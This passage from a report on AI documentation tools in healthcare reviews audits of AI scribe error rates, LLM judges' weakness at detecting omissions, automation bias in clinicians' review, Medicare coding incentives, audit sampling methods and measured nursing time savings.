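| Description of the event (0–2) | 1.86 | 1.94 |
| Explanation of causes (0–2) | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Actions taken or planned (0–2) | 1.27 | 1.43 |
| Quality of writing (1–5) | 3.61 | 4.13 |
| Average length in words | 777 | 733 |

With the tool, reports became more complete without getting longer. Supervisors already described events well, so most of the improvement was in explaining causes, which hospitals need to understand to prevent more falls. Explanations were still the weakest part, though, and the two reviewers often disagreed about them. Both reviewers scored the tool's reports higher for explanation, but the difference was clear in only one reviewer's scores.

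The headings could have revealed which reports came from the tool, so the researchers turned 60 reports into plain paragraphs and had the same reviewers score them again. The advantage in completeness remained, at 1.7 points, but the advantage in writing quality fell to 0.25 points, about half the earlier estimate adjusted for supervisors who wrote several reports.

The comparison has two larger problems. First, supervisors chose whether to use the tool, and recorded use covered only about 40% of eligible reports. No supervisor contributed reports from both periods, so the later group may have cared more about writing good reports. Second, the tool's prompts and the completeness checklist came from the same World Health Organization model, so the tool prompted supervisors for the same items the reviewers counted.

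The study could not measure accuracy, because the software keeps no recording to compare with the report. Accuracy matters more for an investigation than for most records. A placeholder for "contributing factors" is a useful reminder if the supervisor forgot to mention a broken bed alarm. But "not known yet" should be an acceptable answer, because a supervisor who doesn't know why the patient fell may otherwise feel pressed to supply a plausible cause, and the hospital could fix the wrong thing.

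A hospital that copies the project should keep the placeholders, though an ordinary form could provide them too. It should also check a sample of reports against the chart and the accounts of staff who were there.

### When a tool looks only for answers that pay

Nursing homes recorded many more costly conditions after Medicare changed its payment model in fiscal 2020. Acumen's *Quantify Case-Mix Creep Under the Patient Driven Payment Model* (2026), a technical memo for CMS, compares the share of stays with each condition before and after:

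| MDS item | Fiscal 2018 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Malnutrition | 5% | 47% |
| Swallowing disorder | 4% | 21% |
| Depression | 4% | 19% |

Acumen tried to separate changes in patients' health from changes in coding. It used the case-mix index, a number that rises with the expected cost of a patient's care, and split it into three parts:

case-mix index = patients' health and other real differences + the trend from before 2020 + the change that came with the new payment model

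Removing the last part gives a target index. For nursing, the target was 1.485 and the actual index was 1.661, so nursing payment rates would have to fall by 10.6% (1.485/1.661 = 0.894). Speech therapy rates would fall by 15.9%, while physical and occupational therapy rates would rise slightly. Total payments would fall by 3.6%.

MedPAC (2026), which advises Congress on Medicare, also attributes the high nursing and speech therapy scores to the coding of depression, malnutrition and swallowing problems. AHA (2026), the comment letter of the American Hospital Association, opposes further cuts because they could penalize "appropriate adaptation" to the payment model. This objection has some merit, because homes had less reason to look for malnutrition when it didn't affect payment, so the old figure of 5% was probably too low. Acumen's method also counts corrections of earlier undercoding as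 inflation and assumes that a trend of only three years would have continued. But a rise from 5% to 47% is hard to explain by better detection alone. CMS asked for comments and has not yet changed the rates.

The memo does not mention AI, and homes did not need an LLM to find these items. But an LLM makes the search easier, and it can bias the reported total even if every suggestion is correct. Suppose 20 of 100 residents have a swallowing disorder. Nurses miss five of them and wrongly record the disorder in five other residents, so the reported total is still 20. A tool that finds only the missed cases raises the total to 25. If it also found the five unsupported entries, the total would stay at 20.

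A nursing home has an incentive to buy a tool that looks only for missed cases. It has less reason to search harder for falls with major injury, which count against it in Medicare's quality program. In home care, OASIS items on dressing and bathing help determine both payment and quality scores, so an agency that rates a new patient as more dependent may receive more money and later show a larger improvement.

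In the sepsis trial at UCSD, a score improved without clear evidence that patients did better. Physicians who received quick feedback from the LLM's reviews met SEP-1 in 82.9% of cases, compared with 70.1% for the others. Most of the difference came from the fluid requirement, which 1.7% of cases failed with feedback and 13.2% without it. Deaths and intensive care admissions did not differ significantly, though the trial was too small to rule out an effect on deaths. Some physicians may have given more fluid, while others may only have written down why they gave less, since the emails explained how to improve care or documentation. Recording a genuine reason makes the report more accurate but doesn't mean the patient received better treatment.

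A tool for mandated reports should search for evidence both for and against each answer, and treat items that lower payment the same way as items that raise it. It should not show the nurse how an answer would affect payment while she is choosing it. Managers can count how many of the tool's suggestions raise payment and how many lower it. An imbalance wouldn't prove bias, because nurses may miss more conditions than they wrongly record. To check for bias, the nursing home should have a second nurse assess a sample of residents without seeing the tool's suggestions. If she finds fewer conditions that raise payment than the tool's users reported, the home should correct the reports and change or stop using the tool, since inflated answers can lead to liability for false claims.

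## How to check that AI-drafted records are accurate

A hospital that uses draft and sign needs to know how often the drafts contain errors and how often errors remain in the signed records. Most published audits measure only the drafts, and nearly all cover physicians' notes from outpatient visits. Their error rates are a poor guide to nursing flowsheets, but a hospital can use their methods.

### What audits of AI scribes have found

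In the most detailed audit so far, *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes. The team works at Composo, a company that uses AI to check the output of other AI systems. The consultations were recorded British visits with actors as patients, American outpatient encounters, and scenarios the team wrote. The scribes produced 565 notes, most of them in August 2026.

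An LLM searched each note twelve times and proposed 5,898 errors that it rated important enough to review. Two LLMs from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third decided when they disagreed. This process upheld 618 of the proposed errors, but only about 265 were distinct because several searches often found the same one. The upheld errors were spread across 177 notes (31.3%). A physician on the team agreed with 20 of 21 in one sample, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in another.

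The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medications. For example, one scribe replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Two scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The scribes also made up names, sexes and dates missing from the recordings. A scribe connected to the EHR might not need to guess these details. If these errors are excluded, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

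In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis, rated 356 AI drafts of their own notes in the summer of 2024. The AI scribe omitted something the physician would have included in 18% of the drafts, hallucinated in 11.5%, and misused something someone had actually said in 9.3%. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected.

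Ontario's provincial purchasing agency gave vendors two simulated recordings and had medical professionals assess the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed the results for the 20 vendors that the agency approved. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine made up information, such as a plan for blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. These figures count products that made a mistake at least once, so they don't show how often each product errs.

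The agency's selection process is more troubling. Accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, or 4%, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 30%. There was no minimum score for accuracy, so a vendor that scored zero on it could still earn 510 points, when only 371 were needed for approval. Vendors also produced their notes without evaluators watching, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. The agency agreed to set minimum scores and to consider live demonstrations in future, but it refused to give accuracy more weight.

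Critics replied that the tests were out of date. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) quotes the consultant Will Falk as saying it was "not news" that scribes from 2024 hallucinated. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026), the emergency physician Henry Li said that models had been much less accurate then. The Ontario counts indeed don't describe current products, but the notes in the Composo audit date from the summer of 2026, and some of them also name the wrong drug. Giving accuracy only 4% of the points, as the Ontario scoring did, would be just as unwise with today's products.

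### How accurate are records that people write?

An error rate for AI drafts is hard to interpret without one for the records they replace. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for American veterans, compared AI and human notes using five simulated primary care visits. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, wrote notes from the same recordings. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and the human notes scored higher in all five cases.

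The gap was widest for a visit about back pain, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI tools averaged 20.3, according to The Hospitalist. Another visit was a nurse case manager's follow-up with a heart failure patient, a rare nursing example in this research. NEJM Clinician reports that two of the visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the speakers wore masks. The AI tools fell further behind with noise and masks, which are both common on hospital wards.

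However, the clinicians in this study were not writing notes in the middle of a working day. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in an outpatient service, compared 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments and found the opposite. The AI notes averaged 37.1 points out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organized but slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). Perhaps clinicians write better notes than AI scribes only when they have time, but 18 pairs are too few to settle it.

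Physicians' notes contain plenty of errors too. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, a study of a scribe from the vendor Suki, used recordings of 97 visits. Reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, according to Fox and colleagues. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had LLMs compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in some way that mattered, with an average of 10.7 such differences per note in a British collection and 7.1 in an American one. No person confirmed these counts, so they are probably too high. Even so, a hospital shouldn't judge an AI tool against a perfect record.

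None of these studies measured how often nurses' own flowsheet entries are wrong. The closest evidence is on missed drug doses and incident reports, which doesn't help estimate how often a nurse types the wrong urine output.

A hospital should therefore measure its own baseline error rate before it introduces a tool. On a sample of shifts, an observer can write down the readings and care as they happen, and a second person can compare these notes with what the nurses charted. Without a baseline, the hospital can't tell whether an error rate of 5% with the tool is an improvement.

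### Why published error rates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what reviewers count as an error. Fox and colleagues took 115 of their notes, with 1,295 proposed errors, and compared four ways of reviewing them:

| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter LLM, told to refute errors where it could | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| More lenient LLM, same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
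| Both LLMs, with a third to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter LLM, told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes therefore have an error rate of 28% or 97%, depending on the standard. The lower figure probably excludes errors that clinicians would want to correct. The two clinicians who checked samples of the audit's findings also reviewed 13 proposed errors that the LLMs had rejected, and judged all 13 genuine. But they accepted nearly everything they reviewed, so they may have tended to agree with any proposed error.

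The unit also matters. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences. If a note has 30 sentences and errors are independent, the share of notes with at least one hallucination is:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%

So a vendor could truthfully advertise 1.5% or 36% for the same notes. Flowsheet tools have the same problem. In Microsoft's test, a small share of wrong entries could still mean that most dictations contained a mistake. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* instead counted the key clinical facts in each case and found that five products missed or misrecorded an average of 26.3% of them.

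Studies also differ in what they count as a hallucination. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on the risks of AI scribes, notes that some include only false statements, while others also include omissions and inconsistencies.

Reviewers who use the tool tend to find fewer errors than outsiders do. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of earlier research, reports this for speech recognition. The physicians at Davis checked the draft from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and had no transcript to compare it with. But they knew things an outside reviewer would not, such as what they saw during the examination.

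Finally, an audit finds many omissions only if its reviewers look for them and count them as errors. Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two products on scripts based on real visits and found 127 errors in 44 drafts. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's, compared with 76% in the study of five products and 23% in the Composo audit. The two LLMs in the Composo audit upheld 25% of proposed fabrications but only 6% of proposed omissions. A reviewer can check whether a statement appears in the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The LLMs also didn't count a fact as omitted if it appeared anywhere in the note, even under the wrong heading.

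When studies count in the same way, they agree better. Omissions affected 15.4% of notes in the Composo audit and 18% at Davis.

When a vendor quotes an error rate, the hospital should ask what the reviewers counted, per how many words or entries, and whether they listened to the recordings. It should ask separately about omissions. Fox and colleagues mention a vendor that scored 90.2% for captured information without counting omissions it considered minor.

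### What is different about flowsheets

Fox and colleagues point out that their notes contain no structured EHR fields, so their results don't show how often a tool leaves such a field empty. They also didn't test any hospital inpatient records.

Flowsheet entries should be easier to score than notes. A urine output of 150 cc is right or wrong, and so are its row, unit, time and patient. Reviewers will argue less about whether a fact was important enough to include, although they will still disagree about ratings on clinical scales.

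Some omissions should also be easier to find than in a narrative note, because software can list the rows that are due but still empty. But it can't detect that an unexpected finding, such as a red heel, was left out.

Wrong values in a flowsheet may be harder to notice than mistakes in a note, because a sentence in a note usually has others around it that can expose a mistake, while a flowsheet cell contains only a number or a choice from a list. The error can then spread, because other parts of the EHR use these values to draw graphs, calculate fluid balance and trigger warnings.

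AI scribes' notes have included examinations that never took place, and a close equivalent in nursing records is a "normal" finding that nothing supports. Invented names should be rare because the nurse opens the patient's chart before recording. Entries could still end up in the wrong chart, though, and audits of outpatient scribes rarely test for that.

### Do clinicians catch errors before they sign?

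Ontario's minister responsible for government services responded to the audit by saying that practitioners will always review the notes (105.9 The Region, *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, 2026). *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on scribes, found that regulators also treat the clinician's check as the main protection against errors. It warns that this protection is unreliable because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

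The most direct test of clinicians' checking involved messages to patients. In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. For each error, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to correct it properly, according to epocrates, and 35–45% of the faulty drafts were sent without any edits. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply with an error.

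These results are consistent with automation bias, but the physicians may have been hurrying through a simulation with no real patients. Nurses may catch more errors in short flowsheet drafts about a patient they have just seen, or fewer by the fortieth draft of a shift.

Checking can work well when people take the time. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. A physician might be able to spend that long on a visit note, but a nurse can't do so for every set of flowsheet entries.

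A more accurate tool can also make people less careful, because they so rarely find anything to correct. Suppose 8% of draft entries are wrong and nurses catch 70% of the errors:

8% × (1 − 0.70) = 2.4% of signed entries are wrong

If a better model halves the errors in the drafts, but nurses come to trust it and catch only 40%, the result is the same:

4% × (1 − 0.40) = 2.4%

The catch rates here are invented, but the example shows why a hospital should measure errors in signed records as well as in drafts.

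Counting edits is not a good substitute for checking accuracy. At Davis, physicians left 14.9% of drafts unedited, but this was not necessarily careless, since the physicians who rated drafts found no problem in 68% of them. Individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average, and some of that variation probably reflects taste in wording. A sudden drop in edits on one ward is still a good reason to look more closely at its records.

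### Are omissions harder to see?

Biro argues that omissions are harder to notice than wrong statements, because a clinician has to remember what happened to notice that it is missing. With a wrong statement, the clinician only has to recognize that what is on the screen is false. A nurse who reads "dressing on left leg" can picture the patient and see that it was the right leg. If the draft leaves out that the patient also mentioned feeling dizzy, she has to remember it herself, which is even harder if she checks the draft after seeing three other patients.

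The test with patient messages doesn't support this argument. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions and wrong facts about equally often, finding a quarter to a third of each. But the test included only four faulty drafts. Also, a physician answering a message can reread what the patient wrote, while a nurse can't watch the last hour again, so omissions are probably harder for her to catch, although nobody seems to have tested this.

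A nurse can check a draft more easily at the bedside, right after the recording. Before opening it, she should recall the two or three things that mattered most, then look for them in the draft. Recalling them takes a few seconds. She should then check the patient, the time, numbers, drug names, allergies and any "normal" finding, since tools often get these wrong. She should also look for plans that the draft presents as completed. In the Composo audit, one scribe recorded a heart tracing as done when the clinic still had to book it.

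Clinicians can also prevent some errors while they speak. Li often repeats important details back to the patient, which gives the software a second chance to record them and the patient a chance to correct them.

### Can another AI check the draft?

Vendors often use an LLM as a judge, which reads the transcript and the draft and flags problems. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of such a judge on pairs of notes that were identical except for one fact. If the flawed note contained an added or altered fact, the judges scored it below the correct one 79–94% of the time. If a fact was missing, they did so only 50–63% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%. (Ties counted as half.)

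Asking the AI judges more firmly to look for omissions didn't help much. They flagged more notes, including complete ones. Omissions are probably hard to detect because a missing fact leaves no text for the judges to examine.

The LLM did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version of this procedure caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. If 30 of a hospital's 100 drafts lacked an important fact, it would catch about 11 of them, miss the other 19, and wrongly flag about 4 of the 70 complete drafts.

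Newer judges may do better. In the same study, a judge based on Google's Gemini found more omissions and raised fewer false alarms than the GPT-based judge when both were given ordinary instructions. For now, an LLM judge is a cheap way to find some additional errors between audits, but a hospital shouldn't use it to show that records are complete.

### How to audit a documentation tool

The following procedure is for a tool that drafts records from speech. For handoffs and other summaries, the reviewers would compare the draft with the original chart entries instead of a recording.

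1. **Keep the evidence.** Reviewers need the audio, the draft before anyone edited it, and the signed entry. Some products, such as Singapore's incident report tool, keep no recording. The hospital should arrange storage with the vendor before the trial, tell patients about it, and delete the audio once the audit is finished.

2. **Sample by risk.** Take extra entries where mistakes are most dangerous or most likely, such as allergies, drug names, clinical scales and recordings from noisy wards. Include nurses with different accents. Add a random sample of everything else, because some errors will turn up where nobody expected them.

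3. **List the facts before opening the draft.** Two nurses who did not make the recording should each listen to it and write down what belongs in the record. Only then should they compare their lists with the draft. This is the method that helped the LLM judges, and it should help people for the same reason. A third nurse can settle disagreements. If the two reviewers often disagree, the hospital should clarify its charting rules before it blames the tool.

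4. **Count each type of error separately.** The main types are wrong values, statements that the recording doesn't support, omissions, and correct values in the wrong row, hour or chart. Count them in both the draft and the signed record. The difference shows how many errors the nurses caught, and whether they introduced any new ones.

5. **Grade the severity.** The Davis physicians used a scale from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (possible serious and imminent harm), imagining that nobody had corrected the error. Reviewers need written criteria for each grade. When Fox and colleagues had two LLMs grade the importance of facts without written criteria, they hardly agreed (kappa 0.18). With criteria, agreement between two LLMs was much better (0.66).

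6. **Watch some of the care.** A recording can't reveal care that the nurse gave in silence. On a few shifts, an observer should note what the nurse does and compare that with the signed record. This can use the same method as the baseline.

7. **Repeat the audit after every update.** A change to the language model, the speech recognition or the flowsheet layout can introduce new errors. The hospital can keep a fixed set of recordings, made by staff acting as patients, and run them through each new version several times. Hospital staff should do this themselves, so that nobody can pick out the best result. They should also audit a fresh sample of real recordings, in case the vendor has adjusted the product to suit the fixed set.

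Between audits, a short survey can provide an early warning. The one used at Davis took a median of 38 seconds per draft, but most physicians completed fewer than the 20 surveys they had agreed to, despite reminders. Nurses will need time during their paid hours to complete them.

A hospital can also plant errors in drafts to test how well its nurses catch them, as in the study of patient messages. It should do this only in a training copy of the EHR, because a planted error in a real chart could harm a patient.

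### How many entries to check

A small sample gives only a rough idea of the true error rate. Suppose reviewers check *n* = 100 entries and find five errors, so that the observed rate *p* is 0.05. A common formula for the 95% confidence interval, with *z* = 1.96, is Wilson's:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

The estimated error rate is about 2% to 11%. A nurse who dictates 100 entries a shift would have between two and eleven wrong entries in her drafts. The hospital might accept the tool at 2% but reject it at 11%.

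Reviewers may find no errors in a sample even when the records contain some. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 entries would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a sample of 300 with no errors is still consistent with an error rate of about 1%. For a sample of *n* entries with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, reviewers would need about 3,000 entries without an error.

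These calculations assume that the entries are independent, but entries from one recording tend to share the same problems, such as a loud television. If each recording supplies *m* entries and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the sample is worth only this many independent entries:

*n* / ( 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* )

If reviewers check ten entries from each of ten recordings, and errors within a recording have a correlation of 0.1, the 100 entries give about as much information as 53 independent ones (100/1.9). Checking a few entries from each of many recordings is therefore better than checking every entry from a few, although reviewers still need some complete recordings to find omissions.

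Sampling by risk requires one more correction. Suppose high-risk entries make up 10% of the total, and reviewers check 100 of these and 100 others. They find eight errors in the high-risk group and two in the rest. Ten errors in 200 entries looks like 5%, but the overall rate is:

0.10 × 8% + 0.90 × 2% = 2.6%

The hospital should report all three figures, because 2.6% hides the problem with the high-risk entries.

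Comparing two versions of a tool takes much larger samples. Reviewers need about 430 entries from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, and more than 1,000 from each to detect a rise from 5% to 8%. The Composo team similarly warns that its sample of 115 notes produced an interval from 20.5% to 36.6%, which is too wide to distinguish two products that differ by ten percentage points.

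Few hospitals can check thousands of entries after every update, but rerunning the fixed set of recordings takes much less work. Because the old and new versions process the same speech, reviewers can concentrate on the entries that changed, and a smaller sample may reveal a difference. They should review every serious error individually, however few there are. One dose recorded in the wrong patient's chart is enough reason to stop using that function until the hospital knows how it happened.

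## How much time the tools save, and what happens to it

A hospital has to subtract the time spent checking drafts from whatever time a documentation tool saves. In the best measurements so far, nurses save about 15 to 20 minutes a shift, or roughly 3% of working time. Neither of the two main figures comes from a randomized trial, and both have ties to vendors.

### Fifteen minutes in German nursing homes

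Schwabe and colleagues studied voize, the phone app in use at the 14 German nursing homes mentioned earlier. The app combines dictation with draft and sign. Between September 2024 and July 2025, observers followed 52 registered nurses through a full morning shift before the app arrived, and 44 of them through another shift about eight weeks after it arrived. The other eight had dropped out, mainly because of long illness or resignation. The observers watched about 770 hours of work in total.

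They started and stopped a timer for each documentation task. The table shows the average minutes per eight-hour shift. The later figures include estimates for the nurses who dropped out.

| Task | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing or dictating entries | 44.2 | 31.0 | −13.3 |
| Taking notes to enter later | 3.2 | 0.8 | −2.4 |
| Logging in, waiting for a computer and walking to it | 2.2 | 1.2 | −1.1 |
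| Looking up information | 3.5 | 4.8 | +1.3 |
| Reviewing entries | 0.8 | 1.5 | +0.6 |
| All documentation tasks | 53.9 | 39.1 | −14.8 |

After adjustment for the nurses' age, gender and previous way of documenting, the saving was 15 minutes, or 28% of the original time, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 22 minutes. Among the nurses observed twice, a quarter saved more than 22 minutes, another quarter saved less than three or lost time, and one nurse spent 33 minutes longer on documentation than before. Some of this variation must come from differences in how busy the two mornings were.

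Looking up and reviewing entries took about two minutes longer, which cancelled roughly a ninth of the time saved elsewhere. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ronquillo, 2026), a published comment on the study, describes this as a shift from writing to checking, with unknown effects on nurses' confidence in the record and on the errors they notice. A minute and a half of review in a whole shift is very little for a system that relies on nurses to catch the mistakes, so the increase itself is not a concern. However, the observers may have counted some checking inside the app as dictation.

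The study had no control group, so other changes at the homes could explain part of the saving. Managers reported stable staffing and no other major changes to documentation, but the researchers did not record how many residents each nurse looked after on the observed shifts. The nurses had volunteered, and enthusiasts may save more time than their colleagues would. The researchers timed phone disinfection only when it was directly connected with documentation, so they may have missed some of this extra work.

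A more awkward problem is that all the observers, and the first author, worked for the company that makes the app. The company hired the observers for the study, but their pay did not depend on the results, and researchers from the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, trained them. Still, an observer has to decide when charting stops and a conversation with a resident begins, and these observers knew which result their employer wanted. Adjusting for differences between observers changed the results little, but it can't reveal a bias they all shared.

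The records may also have gotten worse. Nurses' ratings of completeness fell from 3.3 to 2.8 on a five-point scale, and their ratings of quality fell from 3.4 to 3.0. These declines were no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing 13 outcomes, but nobody audited the records. Nurses may have saved part of the 15 minutes by writing less.

### Why nurses reported twice the saving

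The same nurses estimated that their documentation time had fallen from 67 minutes to 36, a saving of 31 minutes. They overestimated the time before the app by 13 minutes and slightly underestimated it afterwards, so a hospital that relied on a survey would have reported double the observed saving.

Schwabe and colleagues suggest that tiring work with frequent interruptions feels longer than it is, and that nurses may count more tasks as documentation than the observers did. Both explanations are plausible and apply to other surveys too. An opinion piece about Advocate Health, an American health system, says that more than 80% of its nurses report meaningful time savings (Fierce Healthcare's *AI won’t fix nurse burnout. Nurses will*). This is good evidence that the nurses like the tool, but it doesn't reliably show how many minutes they save.

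The German nurses felt less burdened, which is still a benefit, and they also reported fewer interruptions. Ronquillo argues that the drop in interruptions deserves its own safety study because interruptions contribute to medication errors. However, the nurses were no more satisfied with their workplace than before. They also didn't become more convinced that introducing the app was a good idea. Ronquillo suggests this may be because nurses have to take extra care to protect residents' privacy when they dictate at the bedside, in corridors and in shared spaces.

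The observed baseline of 54 minutes is 11% of an eight-hour shift, and the nurses' own estimate of 67 minutes is 14%. Both are well below the figure from earlier research cited in the paper's introduction, which is about 30% of working time, or about 144 minutes. Anyone who applies the 28% reduction to the usual 30% will predict a saving of 40 minutes per shift, more than two and a half times what the observers recorded.

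### Twenty minutes at Bon Secours Mercy Health

The main figure for American hospital nurses comes from Bon Secours Mercy Health, a Cincinnati-based system separate from Mercy in St. Louis. Brian Weirich and two colleagues described its experience with ambient documentation in *Nurse Leader* in April 2026. HealthExec's *Ambient AI can win big for nursing* reports a saving of 20.6 minutes per nurse in a 12-hour shift. The nurses cared for an average of 4.5 patients, so they saved less than five minutes per patient.

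The paper covered four kinds of flowsheet work: safety and care checks, fluid balance, vital signs, and the head-to-toe assessment. The largest reduction was 94%, for the safety and care checks. These are short, repetitive entries, so that figure is weak evidence about the rest of the flowsheet. A reduction that large is possible only if nurses spend very little time speaking and checking, or if that time isn't counted.

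Weirich and colleagues also say the whole system could reach 36.3 minutes by copying what nurses in the leading units already do. They blame the gap on leadership and adoption, not on the product. Some of it probably comes from how well managers supported the nurses. But the leading units may also have had patients whose care is easier to describe aloud, and some of them may have been lucky.

Luck can matter a great deal when someone picks out the best results. Suppose ten units all really save 20.6 minutes, but chance moves each unit's measured saving up or down with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The highest of ten such results is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the true value:

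20.6 + 1.54 × 10 ≈ 36 minutes

In this invented example, the other nine units could copy the best one perfectly and gain nothing. A hospital should base its budget on the measured 20.6 minutes and treat 36.3 minutes as a target that nobody has shown a whole system can reach. Bon Secours required nurses to use the tool, so a hospital that makes it optional may save less time on average. Weirich has since become chief nursing officer at Microsoft, which sells a nursing tool. This is another reason to want an independent measurement, though it doesn't make the existing one wrong.

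Mercy in St. Louis reports similar savings of 8 to 24 minutes per shift, using numbers from Microsoft, but only for "high-use nurses" (Mercy, 2025). If a third of the nurses on a ward saved 24 minutes and the rest saved nothing, the ward's average would be 8 minutes. Mercy had earlier removed redundant clicks from its software, and Mercy (2025) says this saved nurses an average of 32 minutes per shift, with no draft to check.

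### One saving, five percentages

The same 20.6 minutes can look trivial or impressive, depending on the total a vendor divides it by. Cleveland Clinic's *New initiative streamlines electronic documentation to reduce burden on nursing staff* gives one possible total, about 144 minutes of EHR use in a 12-hour shift. The others come from estimates discussed earlier.

| Compared with | Minutes per 12-hour shift | Share saved |
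|---|---|---|
| The whole shift | 720 | 2.9% |
| All EHR use at the St. Louis hospital | 260 | 7.9% |
| Flowsheets, if they take 31% of the shift | 223 | 9.2% |
| All EHR use at Cleveland Clinic | 144 | 14% |
| Flowsheets, if they take 31% of EHR time | about 80 | 26% |

The 9% and the 26% both rest on the NYU figure, whose meaning is unclear. If the more likely reading is right, the tool at Bon Secours removed about a quarter of flowsheet work, which would be a good result for software that covered four workflows. However, 97% of the nurse's shift would still be unchanged. Only the first row matters for staffing decisions.

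The German saving was 15 minutes of a 480-minute shift, or 3.1%. This is almost the same share as in the other study, although the studies differed in country, type of care and method of measurement. Both may be biased in the same direction, so their agreement doesn't confirm the figure, but 3% is reasonable for planning until better evidence is available.

### The Wisconsin trial

Better evidence may come from *Ambient AI for Reducing Nursing Staff Documentation Time* (NCT07456241), a randomized trial that the University of Wisconsin in Madison began in May 2026. The researchers plan to enroll 250 registered nurses and nursing assistants at one hospital and test whether ambient documentation software reduces the time they spend on flowsheets and improves their well-being.

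The trial uses a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit eventually gets the tool but chance decides when. The three groups of units start in different weeks:

| Group | Weeks 1–7 | Weeks 8–10 | Weeks 11–13 | From week 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usual charting | AI tool | AI tool | AI tool |
| 2 | Usual charting | Usual charting | AI tool | AI tool |
| 3 | Usual charting | Usual charting | Usual charting | AI tool |

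Researchers can compare each unit with itself before the tool, and with units that are still waiting for it. Suppose flowsheet time in group 1 falls by 12 minutes in week 8. If it also falls by four minutes in groups 2 and 3, which are still waiting, perhaps because the hospital is quieter that week, the tool's estimated effect is eight minutes. A before-and-after study like the German one would have given an estimate of 12 minutes. The design also suits a hospital that has already decided to buy, because every unit eventually gets the tool.

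The trial also has weaknesses. From week 14, no units without the tool remain for comparison, so the randomized comparison covers only the first six weeks of use, when nurses are still learning. Because the hospital randomizes whole units, the 250 participants provide less information than independent ones would. Participants must also be willing to use the technology. And if the researchers count only time in flowsheets, they could miss work that moves elsewhere, such as checking drafts on a phone.

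The trial was still enrolling in August 2026, and no results seem to have appeared yet. Hospitals should wait for them before signing a long contract if they can. Otherwise, they could copy the trial's design, since they have to introduce the tool in stages anyway.

### What physicians' scribes have saved

Physicians have used these tools for longer, and the savings in larger studies are also modest. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) compared 1,809 outpatient clinicians who received an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not, across five American academic health systems. For every eight hours scheduled with patients, documentation time fell by 16 minutes (10%) relative to the comparison group, and total EHR time fell by 13 minutes (3%). Time in the EHR outside working hours did not change significantly.

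Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes of documentation time, but only 32% of adopters used it that often. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whom the researchers grouped together, saved about 28 minutes. Their work is closer to a physician's than to a ward nurse's, so this result doesn't show that ward nurses would save more.

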